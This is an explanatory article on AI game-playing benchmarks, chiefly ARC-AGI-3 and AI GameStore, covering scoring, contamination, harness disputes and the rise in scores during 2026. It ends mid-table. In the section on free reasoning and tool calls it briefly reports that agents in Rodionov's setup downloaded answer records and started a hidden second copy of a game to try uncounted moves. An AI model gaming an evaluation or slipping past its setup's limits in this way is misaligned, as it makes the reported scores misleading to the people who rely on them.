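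About ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the set only if at least two of them independently completed every level. The designers revised or dropped games that failed this test, so the claim that humans solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 means that every game in the set passed it.

A typical person does not solve every game. In the published data for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 plays (42%) ended with the game solved. All ten players solved r11l, 6 of 13 solved ls20, and only 2 of 14 solved bp35. Some of the failures were probably due more to impatience than inability. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, and someone stuck on a hard game could earn the next $5 sooner by moving on. The foundation excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort, but milder cases may remain.

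### Contamination of the earlier tests

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 also had private puzzles, but these closely resembled the public ones. The technical report describes how a developer could exploit this by having a model generate and solve similar puzzles, checking the answers automatically, and training the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the model would be thoroughly trained on this kind of puzzle, even though it had never seen the private ones.

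The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or by accident. Its evidence is reasoning that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think produced while working on ARC-AGI-2. The prompt presented the puzzle as a grid of numbers, without mentioning ARC or any colours, but the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the colours ARC uses to display those numbers.

This is strong evidence that the model had seen ARC material in training. It does not show that the model had seen private puzzles, or how much the exposure raised its score. A gap between public and private scores could come from exposure or from the public puzzles being easier. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* lists GPT-4o at 9% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 5% on the semi-private ones, but according to ARC Prize's testing policy, the public puzzles of that test were easier.

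### Public, semi-private and private games

The foundation responded by publishing only 25 of the 135 games. Another 55 are semi-private. The foundation uses them to test commercial models, so it has to send them to the companies' servers, under agreements that the companies keep no data. The last 55 are fully private and are used in a competition where entries run without internet access. ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, had about ten public puzzles for every private one. The private games also use mostly different mechanics from the public ones, so practice on the public games should help less.

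Scores on the public games do not count for the official leaderboard. To show how little weight these scores deserve, the foundation released a program that gets 100% by replaying human moves. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) reports that an agent with internet access appeared to have downloaded a record of results for the game it was playing. Rodionov discarded the results from that setup and cut off the agent's general internet access.

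It is unclear which set is harder. The technical report of April 2026 describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while the testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. This matters because the foundation watches the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of leakage, and that gap means little unless one knows how large it would be without leakage.

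### The scoring formula

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). The technical report calculates it in three steps, for each level *l*, each game *e* and the whole set of games *D*:

S(l, e) = min(1.15, h(l, e) / a(l, e))²

E(e) = min( Σ w(l) for l = 1 to k / Σ w(l) for l = 1 to n, Σ w(l) × S(l, e) for l = 1 to n / Σ w(l) for l = 1 to n )

T = (1 / |D|) × Σ E(e) for every e in D

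Here *a* is the number of actions the agent took on the level and *h* is the human baseline. The game has *n* levels, of which the agent completed *k*, and any level it did not complete scores zero. The weight *w(l)* equals the level's number, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. The first term in the formula for *E* stops an agent from making up for levels it did not complete by playing the others very efficiently. The formula works for any number of levels. The report sets *n* at 5, although under its design rules a game should have at least six levels, and ls20 has seven.

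The foundation sets the baseline for a level at the median number of actions among only the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed the level, the foundation uses the higher of the two middle counts, so the baseline is the third-lowest count whether four or five people finished.

If the baseline is 20 actions, the level scores are:

| Agent's actions | Baseline ÷ actions | Level score |
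|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 100% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 4% |

Without the square, the scores would be 100%, 50% and 20%. The report squares the ratio to separate near-human play more clearly from wasteful play. In *momom2's shortform*, momom2 objects that squaring punishes below-human performance for no good reason and makes the score informative mainly near the human level.

Because the scoring squares efficiency, an agent that solves every level can score lower than one that solves only some of them. An agent that finishes all five levels of a game in twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and never solves the fourth scores 6/15, or 40%.

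To save money, the foundation stops an agent that reaches five times the human baseline on a level, so 100 actions is also the limit in the table. The report calls the effect on scores negligible because a solution at that point earns only 4%. The effect is small for that level, but the agent also loses its chance at the later ones. In a five-level game, an agent stopped on the second level misses the last three, which carry 80% of the total weight.

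### The revision of April 2026

At launch, the baseline was the second-best human's action count, and no level could score more than 100%. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the baseline changed to the human median and the cap rose to 115% on 14 April. The foundation had found at least one level where an unlucky early choice made it impossible to finish in the fewest actions, so a baseline set near the best human result rewarded luck. It had also seen people beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still score below 100% overall. It estimated that the revision raised scores by about half a percentage point.

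The size of the new cap is ambiguous. In the formula above, the cap applies before squaring, so a level can score up to 1.15², or 132%. The maximum is 115% in the report's text and in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, and Banwait writes the formula with the cap outside the square. The difference can be large for an agent whose efficiency varies between levels. If an agent needs half the baseline number of actions on the first four of five levels and twice the baseline on the last, it scores 85% with a cap of 115% and 96.5% with a cap of 132%.

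### Efficiency as a count of actions

The technical report uses the number of actions as a proxy for all the resources a player can use up, including data, time, computing and risk. An action count is easy to compare between people and machines, and it exposes brute force. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) shows how much counting actions can change a ranking. Rudakov's entry completed 12 levels with 278,158 actions and scored 3.64%. An entry that used a language model completed only five levels, with 11,890 actions, but scored 8.04%.

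However, the action count doesn't separate exploration from execution. One agent may spend 10 actions discovering a rule and 30 on a clumsy route, while another spends 30 on discovery and 10 on a perfect route. Both get the same score, although the first learned the rule much faster. The foundation estimates the fewest actions a player who already understands a level would need, which gives an idea of how many go into exploration, but the score doesn't use this estimate.

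The human baseline also comes from people who had little reason to save actions. Their bonus depended on solving games, and although some restarted levels to do better, they lost almost nothing by pressing extra keys. Developers know the scoring formula and can design AI agents for it. An agent may therefore beat the baseline by choosing its moves more carefully, without learning the rules any faster.

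### Reasoning and tool calls that cost nothing

ARC-AGI-3 does not count reasoning, tool calls or anything else that leaves the game unchanged. By contrast, the Stanford competition strictly limited thinking time but didn't penalise players for making more moves.

Like the system of Lehrach and colleagues, Rodionov's agent writes a code world model and plans inside it before acting, but it has to infer the rules from its own play. On difficult games this could take up to about 48 hours, while human testers had to stop after 30 minutes. Trying thousands of moves inside the model is also a kind of brute force, but the score does not count it.

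Scoring systems on their actions but not their computation makes sense for settings where actions are expensive or dangerous and computing is cheap. Computation can't replace exploration entirely, because an agent has to act to see how a hidden rule works, but it can help the agent draw more conclusions from each observation. As a comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn, the score is one-sided, because it ignores the amount of thinking and people had much less time to think.

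The rule also requires computing to be kept strictly separate from playing. In an early version of Rodionov's setup, an agent appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try real moves that wouldn't be counted. Rodionov's current software blocks this.

The foundation limits computation through separate rules. In its official tests, models get no extra tools by default, and each run may cost at most $10,000. The leaderboard shows each run's cost next to its score. Competition entries get nine hours in total on a single graphics processor to play all the games. Systems tested under different limits can have the same RHAE despite using very different amounts of computation.

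## ARC-AGI-3: how scores rose from under 1% to 100% in 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, no frontier model scored even 1% on it. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. Both results come from the 55 semi-private games, but GPT-6.2 Astra used a second harness that ARC Prize had introduced in the meantime, which lets models remember more of a game. Without that harness, it scores 70.3%.

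### The official scores

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and compacts long conversations by replacing the older parts with a summary.

These are the main results on the semi-private games. For models tested before September, the Standard column gives the score in the official harness in use at the time.

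| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

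The last three Standard scores come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on the results the foundation released on 4 December. ARC Prize's *Results* has matching figures for the adapter runs of GPT-6, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2. *Results* lists one score per model without naming the harness, so the 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 is probably an adapter score too.

Progress was slow until the summer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two models. ARC Prize reviewed 160 of their replays and found that they sometimes abandoned a correct hypothesis or kept a wrong one. A common failure was to identify an action's effect correctly but build a false world model around it.

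At the end of June, the best verified score was still 1.5% (Karten, 2026, *Continual Harness*). The official setup was also changing. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* links to a new default prompt that explicitly invites the model to carry information forward with each action. Some of the later improvement may be due to that prompt.

Claude Opus 5 then quadrupled the record to 30.2% in July. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), it also beat five public games that no model had beaten. The foundation had time to test it only at high reasoning effort, so it may be capable of a higher score.

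GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. That figure must come from runs with the Provider Adapter, because a model that efficient would score above 90% under the scoring formula. Astra represented unfamiliar games as compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play and plan moves.

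By November, five models from three companies had scored between 97% and 100% with the adapter, so the test is saturated for top models that use it. It isn't saturated in the Standard harness, where the leading models in the table score between 49.8% and 81.2%. Many smaller models also still do badly. ARC Prize lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8% in October, although both solve more than 60% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

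### What the models could not remember

GPT-5.6 Sol had settled an open problem in mathematics and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*, but it did badly at simple puzzle games. In July, OpenAI investigated why, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to the official harness.

That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to make sense of the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold at most 42 screens. In a longer game, the model would lose the record of its opening moves, the stage when a player usually works out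 the controls.

OpenAI ran Sol again with two settings that it uses in its own products. One retained the model's reasoning between actions, and the other compacted old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two settings, so it is unclear which mattered more.

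News coverage soon compared Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, as in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The comparison doesn't show that Sol had overtaken Opus 5, because the two scores come from different games, and Sol's score in the official harness was nearly twice as high on the public games as on the semi-private ones.

The tests of GPT-6 Astra provide a better comparison, because the foundation ran the same model in both harnesses on the same semi-private games. These are its scores and costs at three levels of reasoning effort:

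| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper because Astra solved the games in fewer actions and so needed fewer requests. It also raised the score a great deal in the Standard harness but hardly changed it with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to none.

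The model should have little or no private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so the result suggests that much of the adapter's benefit comes from keeping a better record of the game and of the model's own replies. That would also mean the older models abandoned some hypotheses in the spring replays because they no longer had a record of them, but nobody has rerun those models with the adapter to check.

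All six runs in the table cost more than the $10,000 that ARC Prize's testing policy allows. Opus 4.8 had also exceeded that limit, and ARC Prize then announced a strict maximum cost per game. If ARC Prize enforced that maximum on the models it tested in July but relaxed it for Astra, the larger budget would also account for part of the rise.

### Harnesses that turn the rules into a program

Other developers did much more than restore the model's memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness called Schema, in which a model writes the rules of a game as a program, tests the program against what happens in the game and uses it to plan, much as in the systems of Lehrach and Rodionov. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* divides the work into two problems. The model must decide which parts of the screen are objects and which of their properties to track,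 and then work out how each action changes them.

In the game ls20, for example, the program might track the player's position, the orientation of the blue shape and the number of moves left. One of its rules might be that stepping on the plus sign turns the shape.

Three groups ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 25 public games, each with a different setup:

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
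| OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

Schema scored 99.0% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. For both Schema results, the researchers reran any game on which it scored below 80%, using a stronger model or a higher reasoning effort, and kept the better score. Human testers had only one attempt at each game, and an agent in an official test can't rerun a game to improve a low score. The results would be lower without the reruns, though probably still far above 38%.

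NVIDIA (2026) reached 100% on the public games with AVO, a coding agent it had first used to speed up programs for graphics chips. AVO keeps a lasting memory of its work, and a supervisor can step in when its progress stalls. Using Claude Opus 5 as its model, AVO completed all 183 levels. NVIDIA describes this as a rise from a 30% baseline, but that baseline matches Opus 5's official score on the semi-private games. The increase is therefore probably due both to AVO and to the public games being easier or more familiar.

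A simpler setup, built with the Strands Agents toolkit, did about as well, with a self-reported score of 99.95%. The agent writes its next moves to a file, and the software carries them out and logs the results. In the research behind it, keeping the history in an outside log and retrieving only the necessary parts took between a sixth and a quarter of the tokens that Schema and a similar harness used, for similar scores.

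All these developers could study the public games before testing their systems on them, which may have raised their scores. In an experiment with Duke University around the time of the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness was made for and 0% on an unfamiliar one, The Decoder reported. This concern applies less to AVO, which NVIDIA built for other work, and to Schema, whose method doesn't depend on any particular game. But only tests on hidden games can show how much of their success carries over to unfamiliar ones.

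### The offline contest

The ARC Prize contest on Kaggle tested entries on hidden games, gave them no internet access, and limited them to nine hours on one graphics processor. Commercial models such as GPT and Claude therefore could not take part. ARC Prize also required prizewinners to publish their code.

An interim prize in June went to The Duck, an entry by the company Tufa Labs that used Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The Duck converts the game into Python variables, which the model explores by writing and running short pieces of code (ARC Prize, 2026). When the conversation gets too long, the software deletes the oldest messages. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools made the model perform worse and that most of its gains came from using better models and showing the model an image of the board. The third-placed entry had an elaborate system for proposing and comparing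 actions, but its best run had that system turned off. Its developer warned that results on the public games predicted leaderboard scores poorly.

Faisal reports that Tufa Labs also won the final contest, with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. Tufa Labs had won ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* in 2025 with 12.58% on three private games.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading system in detail and reports a score of 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Kaggle shows entrants this leaderboard while a contest is running but normally uses other test data for the final ranking, so the score is not directly comparable with the winner's 72.56%.

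Frieder's system uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. To fit it on one processor, Frieder removed some of its components and stored others at three bits per number. In each game the agent works as follows:

1. It tries a short series of actions to test an idea about the rules.
2. It records in its files which rules it has confirmed and which ideas it has ruled out.
3. It saves useful pieces of code as scripts that it can run again.
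4. When the conversation outgrows the model's memory, it continues from these files.

The model's weights do not change in response to the test games, so everything the agent learns about a game is in its files and the current conversation. However, one submission switched after six hours to weights that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices rather than to any single component.

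The contest results indicate that a harness that gives a model a general way to test and record ideas helps it play games the harness's developers have never seen. An open model that fits on one processor, with a good harness, scored higher on hidden games than GPT-6 Astra did in the Standard harness, although the two sets of hidden games may differ in difficulty.

### The dispute over the harness

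ARC Prize used a minimal harness to test every model under the same conditions and make the models' weaknesses easy to see. According to The Decoder, Chollet's more basic argument is that a truly general AI shouldn't need task-specific human guidance when ordinary people manage without it.

OpenAI objected that the harness discarded its models' earlier reasoning, which they are trained to use and which both ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex retain. A test without this reasoning therefore measures a system that few customers use. OpenAI advised anyone comparing models to rely on tests with the settings it uses in its products. It has an interest in this advice, since those settings tripled its score.

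In his response, Chollet ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could create "a potential parity issue", but found this tolerable if the settings and costs were clearly reported. The Decoder took this as a concession that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. When GPT-6 Astra came out five weeks later, ARC Prize published scores from both harnesses.

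OpenAI has the better argument if the goal is to compare a model with people. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and a model that forgets its plan after every move is at a disadvantage that has little to do with how well it learns. Preserving its reasoning between moves removes that disadvantage without giving it any information about the game.

Neither harness gives a neutral comparison between models. A model may score well with an adapter because its company writes better software for summarising conversations. A common harness can also favour one company. After OpenAI published its experiment, people disputed whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features available for Claude. If it had, part of the gap between Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2% came from the interface.

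Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 is slightly ahead with the adapter. Deciding what to write down when memory is limited is a different skill from working out the rules of a game, but the Standard score is still useful because agents need that skill in any task too long to fit in their memory.

### Better models or a better setup

The most widely quoted measure of progress was the rise from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%. TNW, which had printed the comparison itself, later pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" with 99.9%, but this is true only of its score with the adapter.

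At maximum reasoning effort, Sol scored 7.8% in the older setup. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. On this path, the better model added about 55 percentage points and the better harness about 36.

How much of the rise is due to the harness and how much to the model depends on which change comes first, because a harness that preserves memory seems to be worth more to a model that can use it well. OpenAI's experiment changed the harness first, improving Sol's memory, and Sol gained 25 points on the public games. If the effect on the semi-private games was similar, the harness accounts for about 25 of the 91 points and the model for the other 66. In either order, the model accounts for more than half of the rise.

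Without the adapter, Standard scores rose from 0.51% in March to 81.2% in November. Small changes to the prompt and the budget may have helped, but by this measure too, most of the progress came from the models. The harness explains why the best scores are near 100% instead of near 80%.

ARC Prize had expected the best ideas from harnesses to end up inside the models eventually, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique. Astra's compact rules and shorthand look like an example. Schema had to make a model write down a game's rules and plan with them, but only weeks later Astra did something similar on its own.

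### Whether developers trained on similar games

A model that scores higher may have become better at learning new games, or it may have practiced more on similar games. ARC-AGI-3 makes such practice easy to arrange because developers have 25 public games to imitate, and each game automatically signals when a player completes a level, which is the kind of feedback that reinforcement learning needs. Frieder's system records its agents' play in a form suitable for training, which shows that a small team can do part of this work.

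The commercial models' scores fit both explanations. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all went from 35% or less in the summer to above 96% by early November. The companies could have achieved this by starting to train on similar games after the launch, or agents could have improved generally, helped by the new harness. OpenAI announced very high scores for Astra in mathematics and computer security at the same time, which favours the general explanation, although a company can prepare for those tests too.

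Practice on similar games would change what an ARC-AGI-3 score means, even though a model would still have to work out the mechanics of each hidden game. By Chollet's definition, a system that needed thousands of similar games to reach human efficiency is less intelligent than one that needed none, but both would get the same score.

### ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize plans to release its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal writes that it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe the test's subject as open-ended innovation.

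In ARC-AGI-3, the designers know the rules and goal of every game, and the player only has to discover them. The foundation takes the 2026 results, including AI proofs of famous mathematical conjectures, as evidence that frontier systems can work through a problem exhaustively once someone has stated it formally. ARC-AGI-4 is meant to test what these systems can do before a problem has been stated formally.

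## AI GameStore: comparing models with people on popular games

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come from a single studio, which tries to make them unlike any existing game. AI GameStore instead rebuilds popular games and compares how models and people do in their first two minutes of play. When its developers tested seven models from 2025, the best scored 8.5 on a scale where the median person scores 100.

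### The case for sampling human games

Ying and colleagues define a human game as one that people design for other people. Their "Multiverse of Human Games" is the set of all such games that people could imagine and enjoy, including those nobody has made yet. They argue that a system with human-like general intelligence should learn to play these games as well as people with the same experience and time.

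The benchmark uses games partly because they imitate much of what people do. Joshua Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist who worked on the benchmark, calls them "miniatures and abstractions of real-world human activities" in GamesBeat's *Inside Arkadium’s GameLab* (2026), an article sponsored by the games company Arkadium. His examples range from managing resources to deceiving an opponent. Another reason is that new games keep appearing, so a test that draws on them is harder to exhaust.

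Universal intelligence counts every computable environment, whereas Ying and colleagues give no weight to environments that nobody would want to play, however short their descriptions. As with universal intelligence, nobody can calculate an exact score over the whole multiverse of human games. Human games are easy to find, but there is no list of all the games people could design and no rule for how much each should count. In practice, AI GameStore uses app-store charts to decide which games count.

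Popularity charts are a reasonable guide to abilities that most people have, because a game rarely becomes a hit if players can't learn it or get bored within a minute. But popularity also depends on artwork, marketing and what a player's friends are playing, which have little to do with the abilities a game requires. Some important abilities, such as checking a long contract for errors, would also make a dull game. A low score on popular games is therefore good evidence that a model lacks some common human ability, but a high score is weaker evidence that it has them all.

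Popular games are also familiar, so many would not meet the standard for novel games that Ying and colleagues set in their 2025 paper. Someone who has played one tile-matching game already has most of the world model for the next, and a language model's training data probably includes descriptions of many such games.

It may also become harder to tell which games people designed. GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games* attributes 60–90% of the growth in monthly releases on Steam, a large online store for computer games, to games that use AI. But almost none of these games make money, so few would pass a popularity filter.

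### From app-store charts to 100 games

Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* describes a similar proposal by Julian Togelius, who also co-wrote the 2011 plan to measure intelligence through games. In that test, a model would have to win the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store. AI GameStore uses short, simplified versions, which Ying and colleagues produced as follows:

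1. They took the top 100 games in each of five categories from the App Store charts of 15 countries, which gave 7,500 listings, and added 500 independent games from Steam. The number of different games was probably smaller, since a hit can appear in several countries' charts.
2. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged which ones would work as a simple browser game, take only a few minutes, have a numerical score and need no specialised knowledge, such as the rules of poker. This left 100 games.
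3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each game from its description. Every version had to have several levels, run on keyboard controls alone and allow pausing.
4. A test script tried out actions in the game, and the model fixed any bugs it exposed.
5. A person played the game and told the model what to change, until the result was playable and resembled the original. This took about 30 minutes of human work per game.

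The human step was necessary because models often design levels that are trivial or impossible. People can also use this step to add new mechanics, which would bring the games closer to the standard of the 2025 paper.

Twenty-five people checked the resemblance by playing rebuilt games and then watching clips of the original and a randomly chosen other game. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the similarity of the mechanics at 85.6 for the original and 16.8 for the other game. The test is easy to pass, since almost any version of a water-sorting puzzle will look more like the original than like a random game. It also covered only ten of the 100 games.

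Those ten games are public, and the other 90 form a private test set. Developers can still train a model on the commercial originals, but these don't contain the exact layouts and levels of the rebuilt versions.

The filters removed much of what makes games demanding. No game lasts longer than two minutes, and most computer-controlled characters are too simple to adapt to the player. Story games, simulations, real-time strategy games and quizzes are under-represented. Popular Science reports that the average gamer usually figures out even new mechanics in under 10 hours, and a two-minute test misses nearly all of that learning.

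Longer games can separate a higher starting level from better learning during play, which a single two-minute score can't do. The research group Epoch AI tested models on the cooperative card game Earthborne Rangers and found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 outscored models from a year earlier. The newer models started from a higher level, but Epoch AI saw no evidence that they had become better at learning as they played.

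### The experiment and its scoring

Ying and colleagues recruited 106 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person played ten randomly assigned games for two minutes each, so every game had about ten or eleven human players. The seven models were Claude Opus 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 VL 32B, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini) and two from Google (the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5), and each played every game three times. The models received a description of each game and its controls, so they had to discover only the mechanics that the description left out.

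The scoring first converts each result into a percentage of the human median:

score = clip(100 × model's points ÷ human median, 1, 10,000)

The clip raises any score below 1 to 1 and lowers any score above 10,000 to 10,000. The overall result is the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the scores for all *n* games. This keeps a few very high scores from dominating the result.

Suppose that a model gets 50, 20, 20 and 0 in four games. The ordinary average is 22.5. The geometric mean would be 0 without the clip, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. With the clip, it is

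(50 × 20 × 20 × 1)^(1/4) = 11.9

The choice of 1 as the lowest score is arbitrary and makes a large difference. If it were 0.1, the same model would get 6.7.

GPT-5.2 had the highest overall score, 8.5, but the differences among the top six models were not statistically significant. An appendix table whose heading says it covers all 100 games ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro first, with 8.99. The heading is probably wrong, because the table's score for Claude Opus 4.5 matches the one the paper gives elsewhere for the ten public games.

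Every model's results fell into two groups. In 30–40% of the games, the models made almost no progress and scored less than 1% of the human median. In most of the others, they scored between 10% and 30%. GPT-5.2's score of 8.5 therefore does not mean that it typically earned 8.5% of what a person did. The models beat the median person in a handful of games, mostly easy ones in which quickly repeating a simple strategy earns many points.

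The complete failures greatly lower the result. A model that scores 20 in 65 games and fails in the other 35 gets 20^0.65, or 7.0. If it scored 10 in each of those 35 games, its result would more than double, to 15.7. Models could therefore improve a lot on this benchmark by making some progress in games they had completely failed, even if they still played those games badly.

### The weakest abilities

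Three of the researchers independently rated every game from 0 to 5 on how much it requires each of seven abilities. Their ratings agreed well overall, but less well for some abilities than for others. When games were grouped by the abilities they require, the models did worst on those that require memory, planning or world-model learning.

The next table groups the games by the ability they demand most. The scores are the models' geometric means and cover 98 of the 100 games.

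| Main demand | Games | Models' score (human median = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 17 | 15.5 |
| Spatial-temporal coordination (well-timed, precise actions) | 39 | 8.3 |
| Physical reasoning | 6 | 6.9 |
| World-model learning | 3 | 4.2 |
| Planning | 4 | 3.6 |
| Social reasoning | 1 | 3.4 |
| Memory | 0 | – |
| No single main demand | 30 | 4.7 |

More than half of the games mainly test coordination or visual processing. Only three mainly test whether players can discover hidden mechanics, and the figure for social reasoning comes from one game. Scores fell as games required more abilities, and failures in games that combine abilities are hard to trace to one of them. A bad shot in a game like Angry Birds, where the player launches birds at targets, may come from poor physical reasoning, a misread screen or clumsy control.

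Some mistakes were more basic. In the water-sorting puzzle, a player may pour a liquid only onto the same colour. GPT-5.2 often kept trying the same forbidden move, while people also break this rule at first but soon learn it. In the Angry Birds game, the model frequently fired horizontally, ignoring gravity, or away from the targets.

Arkadium, which works with Tenenbaum and Ying, found similar behaviour in its own games. GamesBeat reports that ChatGPT tried 16 times in a row to place a block where it could not fit, despite being told each time that the move had failed. Arkadium sells game data and training environments to AI developers, so it has an interest in showing that models need them.

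### Pausing, screenshots and notes

The harness could account for part of the gap. It pauses the game only once a second, so the model has to choose each second's actions in advance. In a game like Flappy Bird, where the player taps to keep a bird in the air, a person can react as soon as the bird drops, but the model can't correct a mistimed tap until the next pause.

Ying and colleagues checked whether slow reactions explained the low scores by looking separately at games that need little coordination. The models' scores hardly changed, with geometric means between 5.9 and 8.2, so slow reactions probably don't explain most of the gap. They could still have a sizeable effect, because the slower games include many puzzles, and harder planning may have cancelled out the benefit of no time pressure.

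The games also paused while the models thought, which helped them. The models took 12 to 18 times as long as people to finish a game, so they would probably have looked worse in a real-time comparison.

In *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?*, Tong and Zhang (2026) avoid the pauses by having a model write a program that then plays the game by itself. Even strong models struggled with this in 16 games. Slow responses during play can't explain their difficulties, but writing a program to play a game is a different skill from playing it.

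Screenshots create another problem because the model has to infer positions and movement from still images. GPT-5.2 sometimes described a half-full tube as empty, and any plan based on that mistake would fail however good the model's reasoning was. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) provides a harness with perception, memory and reasoning modules that can be switched on and off. Running AI GameStore with and without such modules would help show how many of the apparent planning failures are perception errors.

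The scratchpad may matter even more, because a model loses anything from before its last request that it didn't write down. The models' poor results in games that require memory may partly reflect poor note-taking. Reasoning effort may also have been too low, since the models ran on default settings. GPT-5.2 used a median of about 108,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per game, or roughly 900 per request if it made all 120.

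In the revised paper of November 2026, Ying and colleagues report a test with a stronger harness, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. With Claude Opus 4.6, it scored 12.46 on the ten public games, compared with 5.91 for Claude Opus 4.5 in the original harness. They attribute the difference to the harness, but the model also changed, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

Better memory settings roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. If GPT-5.2's score of 8.5 tripled, it would still be only about a quarter of the human median. The harness probably made the 2025 models look worse than they were, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap with people.

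### The gap in late 2026

The revised paper gives no results on the full set of 100 games for any model released in 2026. The 8.5 therefore measures 2025 models and doesn't show the current gap between AI and people.

ARC-AGI-3 scores rose steeply during 2026, which suggests that newer models would do much better, at least on the 55 AI GameStore games that are turn-based or puzzle-like.

The other 45 games depend on quick reactions, and the evidence for those is less encouraging. *AtariBench* (2026) tested nine models in 30-second runs of Atari games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were among the strongest. It also compared the models with programs trained specifically for 16 of the games, and these programs ranked first in 14. However, both language models are older than the ones that did well on ARC-AGI-3, and comparing a model with a program trained on one game is different from comparing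 it with a person seeing the game for the first time.

Practice on other games can also raise scores. *Game2Player* (2026) reports that training small models on recorded gameplay improved their progress by more than 20 percentage points on GameWorld, a benchmark that includes none of the training games. First-time human players averaged 82.6% progress there, playing in real time. If larger models benefit in the same way, developers could narrow the gap with people on AI GameStore without seeing its private games.

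## How the choice of games, baseline and average changes the result

The designers of a game test choose how to combine its many separate results into one score or ranking. The table compares these choices for five of the tests.

| | Stanford competition | Atari | GVGAI planning track | ARC-AGI-3 | AI GameStore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
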